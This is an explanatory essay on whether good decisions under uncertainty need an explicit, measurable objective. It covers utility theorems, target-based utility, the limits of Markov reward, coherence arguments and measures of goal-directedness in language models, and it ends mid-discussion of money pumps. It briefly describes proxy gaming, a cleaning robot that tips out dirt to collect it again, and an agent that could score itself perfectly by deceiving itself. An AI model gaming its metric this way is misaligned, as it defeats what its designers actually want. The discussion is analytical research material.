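# Does deciding well under uncertainty require an explicit, measurable target?

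## What the claim says and the four things it can mean

Many decision analysts, economists and computer scientists hold that an agent facing uncertainty needs something definite to aim at, such as a score, a numerical target or a function that ranks every possible outcome. Others think an agent can choose well while its aims are vague, conflict with each other or change as it learns. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, state the first view: "The foundation for any decision is a clear statement of objectives." They add that decision makers need attributes (scales of measurement) to compare the consequences of their options.

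Take a town beside a river that may rise over the coming decades. The council can build a concrete wall, raise an earth levee or do nothing. Its engineers estimate the net benefit of each option, in millions, for three cases.

| Option | River rises little | River rises moderately | River rises a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 4 | −10 |
| Levee | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Wall | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The figures are fictional. Doing nothing comes out best if the river rises little, the levee in the middle case and the wall in the worst one, so the figures don't settle the choice. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, uses the same layout, with options down the side and possible states of the world along the top. He stresses that people can use decision theory to choose once they have framed a problem this way, but that the theory doesn't require them to frame it so. A council may be unable to fill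 in such a table because it cannot list its options or foresee what a flood would do. Every cell in this one also depends on someone's judgement of how to value flooded kitchens and a lost view of the water in money.

### Aims and kinds of uncertainty

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The millions in the table are amounts of money, not utilities. If losing 10 million would bankrupt the town, that loss may be far more than ten times as bad as losing 1 million, and the town's utilities would have to reflect that.

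Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bradley's example is a traveller with an appointment to keep. Walking makes him a little late whatever happens, which he rates at −1. He rates the bus at 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If heavy traffic has a probability of one half, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. That is higher than −1, so he should take the bus. If the probability of heavy traffic is above two thirds, he should walk.

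An objective function is a formula that an agent or designer writes down, for example in a spreadsheet or program, and computes in order to choose or search. A utility function, by contrast, may only be an observer's description of someone's choices. A target is a level of some quantity that an outcome reaches or misses, such as "no more than fifty flooded homes". Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, regard pass-or-fail goals as crude because a taxi can reach its destination by many routes, some quicker, safer or cheaper than others.

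A proxy measure is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give the example of school test scores, which stand in for good education. The two rarely match exactly because, as Braganza (2022) explains in *Proxyeconomics*, people have to build the measure with limited time and money, from information they can get now. For example, a journal editor would like to know whether a study will replicate but cannot find out before accepting it. A loosely held goal is an aim that guides choice but is vague, plural or open to revision, such as "keep the town safe and a good place to live."

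Uncertainty also comes in kinds. Under risk, the council knows how probable each column of the table is, perhaps from a long record of river levels. With unknown probabilities, it trusts the three columns but does not know how probable each one is. (Bradley warns that authors draw these lines in different places; he reserves "ambiguity" for partial ignorance of the probabilities.) RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how the system works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The disagreement about value bears most directly on the need for a metric. Residents who differ over what a flooded church is worth cannot agree on the entries in the table, so even perfect probabilities would not give them an agreed expected utility to maximise.

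### Four readings of the claim

"An agent needs a metric" can mean that its aim must be representable, explicit, measurable or fixed. An aim is representable if some utility function fits the agent's choices, even if the agent has never considered one. It is explicit if the agent or its designer states it or computes it. It is measurable if someone can observe how far the agent has achieved it and express that as a number. It is fixed if it stays the same over time. People easily confuse these readings, but an agent can satisfy one and fail another.

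Russell and Norvig describe a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the square it is on is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. They award one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and assume that clean squares stay clean and that the robot's sensors never err. Under those conditions, no other program has a higher expected score. The program contains one rule and no score. Nothing inside the robot counts the clean squares or describes it as maximising something, though an observer can do both.

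Now suppose the council publishes its formula for net benefit and then votes on the options in pairs. It picks the levee over doing nothing, the wall over the levee, and doing nothing over the wall. Majority voting can produce this cycle even if every councillor ranks the options consistently. The council has published an explicit, measurable aim, but no utility function fits its choices, because the wall would have to score both higher and lower than doing nothing.

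An aim can also be explicit but impossible to measure. A council might resolve to maximise the well-being of everyone who will live in the town over the next two centuries. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) say that their own work as AI safety researchers has this kind of aim, because they care whether an intervention on an advanced AI system led to a catastrophe but can observe only proxies for that. Finally, an aim can be explicit and measurable in any given year but never fixed, as when a council applies a formula faithfully but changes the weights after every election.

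| Case | Representable | Explicit | Measurable | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum robot with one rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Council whose votes go round in a circle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council that maximises well-being over two centuries | Yes, if its choices are consistent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Council that reweights its formula after elections | Within each term | Yes | Yes | No |

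People's own aims are often less explicit than they suppose. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked business students to list everything that mattered in choosing an MBA programme, a choice they had recently made. The students then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of 28. The 62 who completed the task correctly ticked, on average, 6.0 objectives that matched their own lists and 7.6 that they had failed to list. About 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. A printed list may prompt people to tick objectives they would never have acted on, which would inflate the 7.6 figure, but this does not easily explain omissions from the top five. Bond and colleagues conclude that decision makers need help in stating their objectives. However, the students may have cared about the missing objectives all along without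 spelling them out. The study did not test whether the unlisted objectives had influenced the original choice, or whether a fuller list would have improved it.

Representability is the weakest of the four in one respect, because it may imply nothing about how an agent thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a disagreement on this point. Psychological realists take utility to be a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire, while formalists take it to be a convenient way of representing preferences. For a formalist, the claim that every rational person has a utility function means only that each person's preferences fit together in a certain pattern, whether or not the person calculates.

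### Three strengths of "requires"

The word "requires" is also ambiguous. It can mean that deciding without a metric is irrational even if things turn out well, that success is impossible without one, or only that having one usually helps.

Russell and Norvig hold that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function whose expected value it tries to maximise. This requires only that the agent's behaviour can be represented by such a function. They make a more modest claim about explicit utility functions, which give an agent more flexibility, help it learn, and let it trade speed against safety when it cannot have both. They insist that having one is not the only way to be rational, and offer the vacuum robot as proof. The and shorthand "rational agents have utility functions" conflates the two claims. Even the stronger claim is open to dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia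 lists four challenges to it, from infinite value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

Each version of the claim needs different evidence. A single agent that succeeds without a metric refutes the claim that success is impossible without one. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that a metric usually helps, which has to be tested by comparing many cases. Results alone cannot settle what rationality demands, because a sensible choice can turn out badly and a foolish one can turn out well. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who sensibly crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner.

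### Who decides what counts as doing well

Suppose the town never writes a formula down. The council argues for a year and settles on one of the three options, and people later agree that it chose well. If they judge by the number of homes that stayed dry, a defender of metrics can reply that there was a metric all along. If they refuse to name any standard, it is hard to see what their verdict rests on. Defenders of metrics face the same problem, since anyone who reports that towns with numerical targets did better has already chosen a standard for "better". The circularity problem is that a test of whether agents need a standard seems to presuppose one.

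Clifton and DiGiovanni make a related argument against choosing norms of rationality (the rules for forming beliefs and making decisions) by seeing which ones "win". They consider four things that winning could mean and argue that none narrows the choice much.

The first is avoiding dominated strategies, which are plans that are worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Nobody defends such plans, but the usual arguments show only that an agent risks following one unless an observer can model its behaviour as if it maximised expected utility under some set of probabilities. They don't show that the agent must use any particular procedure to decide. An agent may use ranges of probability instead of single values to rule out some plans, choose among the rest on moral grounds, and still never accept a sure loss.

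In their view, good performance in the long run is no better a guide. The relevant mathematical results concern agents that try various strategies, watch the outcomes and keep what has scored best. Such an agent must be able to see its scores and try again after a disaster, and people who worry about the far future can do neither.

A good track record is also a reason for trust only if similar causes are at work in the new case. Gut feeling may be a fair guide to a stranger's character but a poor guide to share prices, and we distinguish the two cases by our beliefs about how each works. If past success has to justify those beliefs too, the justification never ends. The last candidate is agreement with intuitions about correct behaviour. Clifton and DiGiovanni find this odd in anyone who judges actions by their consequences, because such a person has no reason to favour a decision rule merely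 for recommending the act that seems intuitively correct.

They conclude that norms of rationality must rest partly on principles people accept for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. One reader commented on the post that these principles are pragmatic after all, since people would drop them if they kept leading to wrong conclusions. The post includes an answer taken from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that anyone who expects the razor to keep working because it has worked so far is already using it.

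The argument is strongest in the cases it was made for, where nobody will observe the outcome or be able to repeat the choice. A town that floods every few years can learn a good deal from its own record about which ways of choosing serve it, but only after deciding what counts as harm. Under this argument, neither side can prove what rationality requires by claiming that its approach, whether metrics or loose goals, gets better results.

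The claim is less circular if we distinguish the designer's standard from the agent's. Russell and Norvig call the designer's standard a performance measure. It scores what happens in the environment, and it has to lie outside the agent, because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deceiving itself. A utility function is the agent's internal copy of that measure, though an agent may not have one. This distinction explains why our verdict on the vacuum robot can change even if the robot doesn't. Once both squares are clean, it keeps moving uselessly between them, which loses no points under the original scoring but a great many if the designer deducts a point for every move. The distinction also explains how a designer can choose the wrong measure. If the score is the amount of dirt collected in a shift, a robot that maximises it may clean the floor, tip the dirt out and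 clean it again.

Work on machine learning formalizes the same separation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the designer a true reward function, r\*, and the agent a proxy, r̂, that only approximates it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), the designer may observe things the agent cannot, and gives the agent a learning signal that reflects preferences over what the designer sees. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a further distinction within a single agent, between the states the agent pursues, such as eating an ice cream, and the quantity by which it learns which states are worth pursuing. Economists' utility functions serve as both, which makes the difference easy to miss.

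An experimenter can count how often a search program finds its way out of a maze even if nothing in the program refers to the exit. The program doesn't use the count, but she needs it to report a result. Her experiment can therefore refute the claim that the searching agent must have an explicit aim, but not the claim that somebody must. If she runs a hundred programs and keeps the one that escaped most often, her metric has helped to produce the success, and the program is no longer a clean example of success without an explicit target.

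In principle, a theorem can establish that choices with certain properties are representable, and philosophers can examine whether rationality requires those properties. Simulations can compare ways of choosing by a score that the modeller has picked. Experiments can test whether giving people or algorithms an explicit aim changes how well they do on an evaluator's measure, on the tasks tested. The records of organisations come closest to the town's situation, but nobody can rerun the events without the target.

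## Theorems that turn consistent preferences into a utility function or a target

A representation theorem is a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising some quantity. The best known comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. People who think a rational agent must have a utility function often have this theorem in mind.

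Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to one. Building the levee is a lottery over sums of money, provided the council knows the probability of each column in its table. An agent can also face a mixture of two lotteries, written pA + (1 − p)C, which gives it lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ∼ B means that it likes them equally. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) rewrites the proof so that a computer can check every step. It states the four axioms in almost the same way as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

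| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or likes them equally | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 |
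| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged | A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p between 0 and 1 |

Completeness requires a council comparing any two options to prefer one or like both equally, so a council with no view on how they compare violates it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions virtues such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers think nobody can rank against each other. Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept. A council violates this condition if it would turn down any sum of money to avoid adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a drowning.

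Independence is the most disputed of the four. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that shows why. In the first, people can have $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. No utility function over sums of money fits this common pair of choices.

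Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order as the preferences. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Building utilities from gambles

We can assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome in the flood table (a gain of 10 million) and 0 to the worst (a loss of 10 million). To find the utility of gaining 6 million, we offer the council a choice between 6 million for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The council will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and the 6 million if p is close to 0. By continuity, it is indifferent between the two at some value of p. If that value is 0.8, then U(6) =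 0.8.

Suppose the council's other answers are 0.5 for a gain of 2, 3 or 4 million and 0 for breaking even, and that the three river levels are equally probable. The levee yields 6 million, 6 million or 0, each with a probability of one third. Independence allows us to replace each of these sums with the gamble that the council likes equally well. The levee then becomes a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with a (0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.53 chance of the best. We can convert every other option in the same way, so the council only has to compare the options' chances of the best outcome. Each option's chance is its expected utility.

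This procedure requires the council to have probabilities already, but the statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to derive them from preferences between acts. An act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, as each row of the flood table does. If an agent's preferences obey Savage's axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities for the states, and a utility function, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Choices between bets reveal these probabilities. A council that would rather bet on a large rise in the river than on a die landing on six, for the same prize, must think the rise has a probability greater than one in six.

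Savage's theorem therefore applies to a town with no record of river levels, but only if the town has a single, complete ranking of acts. Under deep uncertainty, residents may disagree about the model or about what a church is worth, and the town may then have no such ranking.

### Maximising the chance of reaching a target

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved that an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms can be described equally well as trying to reach a target T without being sure where it lies. A firm may aim to satisfy its customers without knowing exactly what they require, and many people want to be successful without knowing how much money or leisure that would take. The agent chooses the option most likely to produce an outcome X at least as good as T.

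To calculate this chance, take each outcome x that an option could produce, multiply the probability of x by the probability that x would be good enough, and add up the results. Here are the two formulas side by side:

- Chance of reaching the target: P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(x ≥ T) · P(x)
- Expected utility: EU(X) = Σ U(x) · P(x)

Maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the chance of reaching an uncertain target T if U(x) = P(x ≥ T). We can always make this substitution, because Savage's utility function is bounded and never falls as outcomes improve. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that an uncertain quantity lies at or below each level. Every utility function can therefore be read as describing the agent's uncertainty about some target. Nobody who observes only the agent's choices can tell which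 of the two it is maximising.

In the flood case, suppose the council's target is a net benefit of 1 million with probability 0.5, 5 million with probability 0.3 and 8 million with probability 0.2. A benefit of 6 million would meet either of the two lower targets, so its chance of meeting the target is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A benefit of 2, 3 or 4 million has a 0.5 chance, 10 million is certain to meet the target, and zero or a loss never does. These chances equal the utilities that the council gave when we asked it about gambles. The table shows each option's chance of meeting the target when the three river levels are equally probable.

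| Target | Probability of this target | Do nothing | Levee | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 5 million | 0.3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 8 million | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall chance of success | | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Expected utility gives the same figures: (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.50 for doing nothing, (0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.53 for the levee and (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.50 for the wall. A council certain of its target would build the wall if the target were 1 million, build the levee if it were 5 million and do nothing if it were 8 million. A council that settles on one figure too early may therefore choose differently from one that allows for its uncertainty about the target.

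The target model also explains the council's odd view that breaking even is no better than losing 10 million. The council's lowest possible target is 1 million, so it treats every result below that as an equal failure. A council that preferred breaking even to losing 10 million would have to give some probability to a target between −10 million and zero.

Bordley and LiCalzi use the same translation to explain attitudes to risk. If the agent thinks low targets are the most likely, each further gain adds less to its chance of success, so it avoids risk. If it thinks the most likely target is the status quo, with higher and lower targets about equally likely, it avoids risk with gains but takes risks to avoid losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described that pattern in prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose.

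In this model an agent can be vague about what counts as success and still have a utility function. Bordley and LiCalzi describe a board on which one executive puts the lowest acceptable profit at 8% to 12%, another at 9% to 11% and a third at 10% to 14%. The executives can ask each other for evidence, which Bordley and LiCalzi expect to be easier than arguing about values, though they don't test this experimentally. The executives must also be willing to state odds, which someone with a truly open-ended aim may not be able to do.

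The model also allows the target to move over time. If the agent expects its target to drift at random, its uncertainty about the target grows the further ahead it looks, so the utility function it predicts for itself in ten years differs from the one it has now. As it learns more, it will revise those predictions and may no longer want to carry out its earlier plans.

The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of the outcomes, meaning that the chance that a given result is good enough does not depend on which state of the world produced it. Bordley and LiCalzi describe an investor with two share portfolios that earn the same nominal return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. Suppose the return is 6% and the investor needs her money to grow by 2% in real terms. She gains about 5% and meets her target if inflation is 1%, but loses nearly 2% if it is 8%, so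 a single utility U(6%) cannot represent both cases.

She can fix this by stating both the return and the target in real terms, which removes the link to inflation. If no change of units does this, she can set a separate target for each state and weight the chance of success in each state by that state's probability. The town would need separate targets if its residents would forgive a poor result after a great flood. If the target falls to zero whenever the river rises a lot, the 4 million that doing nothing produces after a moderate rise has only a 0.5 chance of being enough, while the 4 million that the wall produces after a large rise is certain to be enough.

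The agent in this model compares every option and chooses the one most likely to reach the target. This differs from satisficing, in which an agent stops looking once it finds an option that is good enough.

### Agents that act over many steps

The council chooses once, but a robot or a game-playing program acts repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, programs learn by trial and error, receiving a number called a reward after each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total reward.

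Programmers usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each action from the values of the situations that can follow it. Many existing learning and planning algorithms rely on dynamic programming.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In its setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice might define her task as a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of events they could lead to. The result holds for all three kinds of definition. One task that no Markov reward can express is to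 cross a grid while always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Another example has two situations and two actions, and Bob must take a different action in each. If Bob is a night guard, for instance, he might have to lock exactly one of two doors. Locking only the first and locking only the second are both acceptable, so both plans must earn the highest possible total reward. If the reward depends only on the door in front of him and whether he locks it, both plans can earn the highest total only if locking and not locking earn the same at each door. But then locking both doors, or neither, also earns the highest total.

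Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express some but not all of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the policies within a set became more varied. They devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. So a designer who doesn't know which environment her agent will face may be unable to write the right objective, even if she knows exactly what she wants.

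*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these are counterexamples, and that they don't establish exactly which tasks rewards can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives such a condition for preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If those preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility that the step brings. However, the agent may have to remember everything that has happened in order to compute it. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and t·A the lottery in which t comes first and A follows. For each t there must be a number γ, from 0 to 1, such that for all A and B:

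1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A

If t comes first, the agent's preference for A over B becomes γ times as strong. If γ is 1 and a coin toss decides between two histories, the agent doesn't care which one t would delay. Given all five axioms, the utility of a history h with t in front of it is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step. If the step earns 2, γ is 0.9 and h is worth 10, the whole history is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

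Since γ cannot be negative, an earlier step can weaken a preference about what comes later but cannot reverse it. The guard's task requires a reversal, because he should lock the second door if he left the first open, and leave the second open if he locked the first. The designer can solve this by making whether the first door is locked part of the description of the guard's situation at the second door.

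A goal that penalises variable results has the same difficulty. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward can produce that behaviour unless the description of the situation includes the first result.

Even the repaired hypothesis depends on the original four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must deny that any goals are incomparable or lack a common scale.

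### What follows for an agent without a metric

The theorems support only one of the four readings of the claim, namely that an agent's aim must be representable. A council that decides by discussion could satisfy every axiom without ever writing down a number. The utility U(6) = 0.8 came from asking the council about gambles, not from measuring the town. The theorems concern preferences at one time, so they don't require the council to keep the same preferences next year.

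The theorems also take the axioms as given. Whether violating them harms an agent is a separate question. Some explicit metrics violate them. Suppose a council seeks the highest expected net benefit but allows at most 50 flooded homes on average. Plan A brings 2 million and floods 40 homes, while plan B brings 6 million and floods 60, so the council must choose A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or is replaced by plan C, which brings nothing and floods 20 homes. Choosing A now means an average of 1 million and 30 flooded homes, and choosing B means 3 million and 40. Both are within the limit, so the council switches to B, which violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has an example with the same structure, and another in which a limit of this kind violates continuity. The theorems don't settle whether the council's rule is irrational or independence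 is too strict.

Another objection is that representability is too easy to achieve, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, describes a robot that only twitches. If a utility function gives 1 point whenever the robot does what it would in fact do after the history so far, and 0 points for anything else, the robot maximises it perfectly. The same method works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Shah, an AI safety researcher, was replying to the argument that highly intelligent machines must pursue goals because they must maximise expected utility. He accepts that a machine with an explicit utility function would probably pursue goals, because a function that someone has written down is likely to be fairly simple.

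By this method, even the council whose votes go round in a circle has a utility function. The function assigns 1 to choosing the levee over doing nothing, 1 to choosing the wall over the levee, and so on. The council lacks a utility function only if we define the outcomes as just the wall, the levee and doing nothing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem therefore constrains choices only once somebody has decided what counts as an outcome. Shah thinks the theorem can still usefully guide an agent that already has probabilities and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't show that every agent must have such a ranking.

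Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that this settles only what is logically possible. The axioms may rule out no behaviour and still make some behaviour much more likely. She also argues that consistency depends on an agent's inner preferences as well as its actions. Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. An observer could invent a utility function that fits all three choices. But if the program actually prefers that its owner have a good membership and more money, it has paid an extra dollar for nothing, and either the program or its maker has a reason to change how it chooses.

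Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one are happily chatting, while the couple in the other cannot agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once the couple settle their argument. She expects an agent that resolves its conflicts to end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it used to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start caring strongly about one exact sequence of trades.

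Her reply defends a weaker claim than the original. She says she doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans consistent. She also doubts that the argument applies to anything that doesn't already have preferences. Her argument also works only if we can find out what an agent wants other than by fitting a utility function to its behaviour.

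### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

We can give the claim more content by asking how well a particular goal predicts what an agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The analyst picks something the agent might care about, such as whether a mouse gets a piece of cheese. For each level of success, the analyst works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it and uses that as a model of the mouse, so that the model assumes nothing else about it. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the mouse's moves than blind guessing does.

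Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any agent that can't influence its supposed goal.

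The twitching robot loses its perfect score here because the analyst can leave an agent's actions off the list of things the agent might care about. If the analyst includes them, every agent that behaves predictably gets the highest score again. In tests on a simulated grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues also found that the score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. If many routes lead to a goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to.

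Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that no such score is objective, because it depends on how the analyst describes the goal. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win by a certain margin may play many of the same shots. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, random movement looks the same as the best possible pursuit. They conclude that the score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. MacDermott and colleagues largely agree, and present their measure as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But once an analyst has chosen the variables, the prediction can fail, whereas Shah's utility function cannot, because it is constructed to fit whatever behavior is observed.

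A low score may also reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They first test how well a model performs each part of a task, and use the results to predict how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

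so 1 means that the model did as well as it could. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different answers each time. Many took too few measurements, although they had shown in a separate test that they could estimate a block's height. Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of 1 on some tasks. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores themselves are out of date. The method also takes for granted that the experimenter has given the model a goal, and measures only how fully the model pursues it.

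Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to find its way to a goal square on a grid. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that collecting keys was one of its goals. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read information from the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves broadly fitted that map. This is closer to the inner evidence that Grace's argument requires, though a map of the goal's position is not a utility function.

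Other researchers have fitted utility functions to language models' stated preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that these functions predict the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes in four areas, including countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. This supports the "representable" reading, because the models' choices could have contradicted one another. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave.

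The form of the question matters too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models for numbers, such as how much a person with certain tastes would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The answers had large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the inconsistencies may not extend to any preferences of their own. But a program that maximised an explicit metric built from such answers would be maximising a function that doesn't match the judgements it came from.

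## Arguments that an agent without a single utility function loses out

The theorems do not establish whether violating the axioms harms an agent. The usual argument that it does is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who could have any of three contracts.

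| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers C to A because it pays much more. When the gap in pay is smaller, she chooses by prestige, so she prefers B to C and A to B. She starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She is back to her original contract but $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. A contractor who charged for each change of plan could do the same to the council whose votes form a cycle.

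An academic who knew the whole scheme in advance would stop it. She can foresee that she would pay for the last swap, from B back to A, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A and $60 less. She would rather keep C. She therefore pays $20 for C, which she prefers to A, and refuses the second swap.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a pump that works even on people who look ahead. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the dean first offers to let her keep contract A, with no further offers, for $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C at the last offer. The second offer would therefore be a choice between B and C, and she would take B. Refusing to pay now means ending up with B, and she prefers A to B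 by more than $20, so she pays for a contract that she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. Earlier pumps of this kind assumed that she would go on trusting her own judgement even after an irrational choice. This one doesn't, because she pays at the first offer and that ends the game.

Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality demands. He assumes that if a set of preferences would force a loss in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. He says he isn't trying to show that consistent preferences are useful, or that anyone is likely to meet such a dean, so his argument gives a town no reason to expect worse floods. A sceptic might also say that the academic saw each of the dean's original swaps as an improvement, so it isn't obvious why the lost $60 should count for more than the three gains. The later version is harder to dismiss, because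 she gets nothing for the $20 she paid that she didn't already have.

### Options the agent cannot rank

Suppose that the town's flood plan can save either the old church (A) or the riverside wood (B), and that the council can't rank them. If the council liked them equally, a grant of 1,000 for saving the church would make it prefer the church. If it still can't rank them with the grant, it has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

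Let A− be the plan that saves the church but costs the town an extra fee of 1,000. The council prefers A to A−, but can't rank either of them against B. It has already adopted plan A when an official makes two offers:

1. He offers to change the plan from A to B. The council doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
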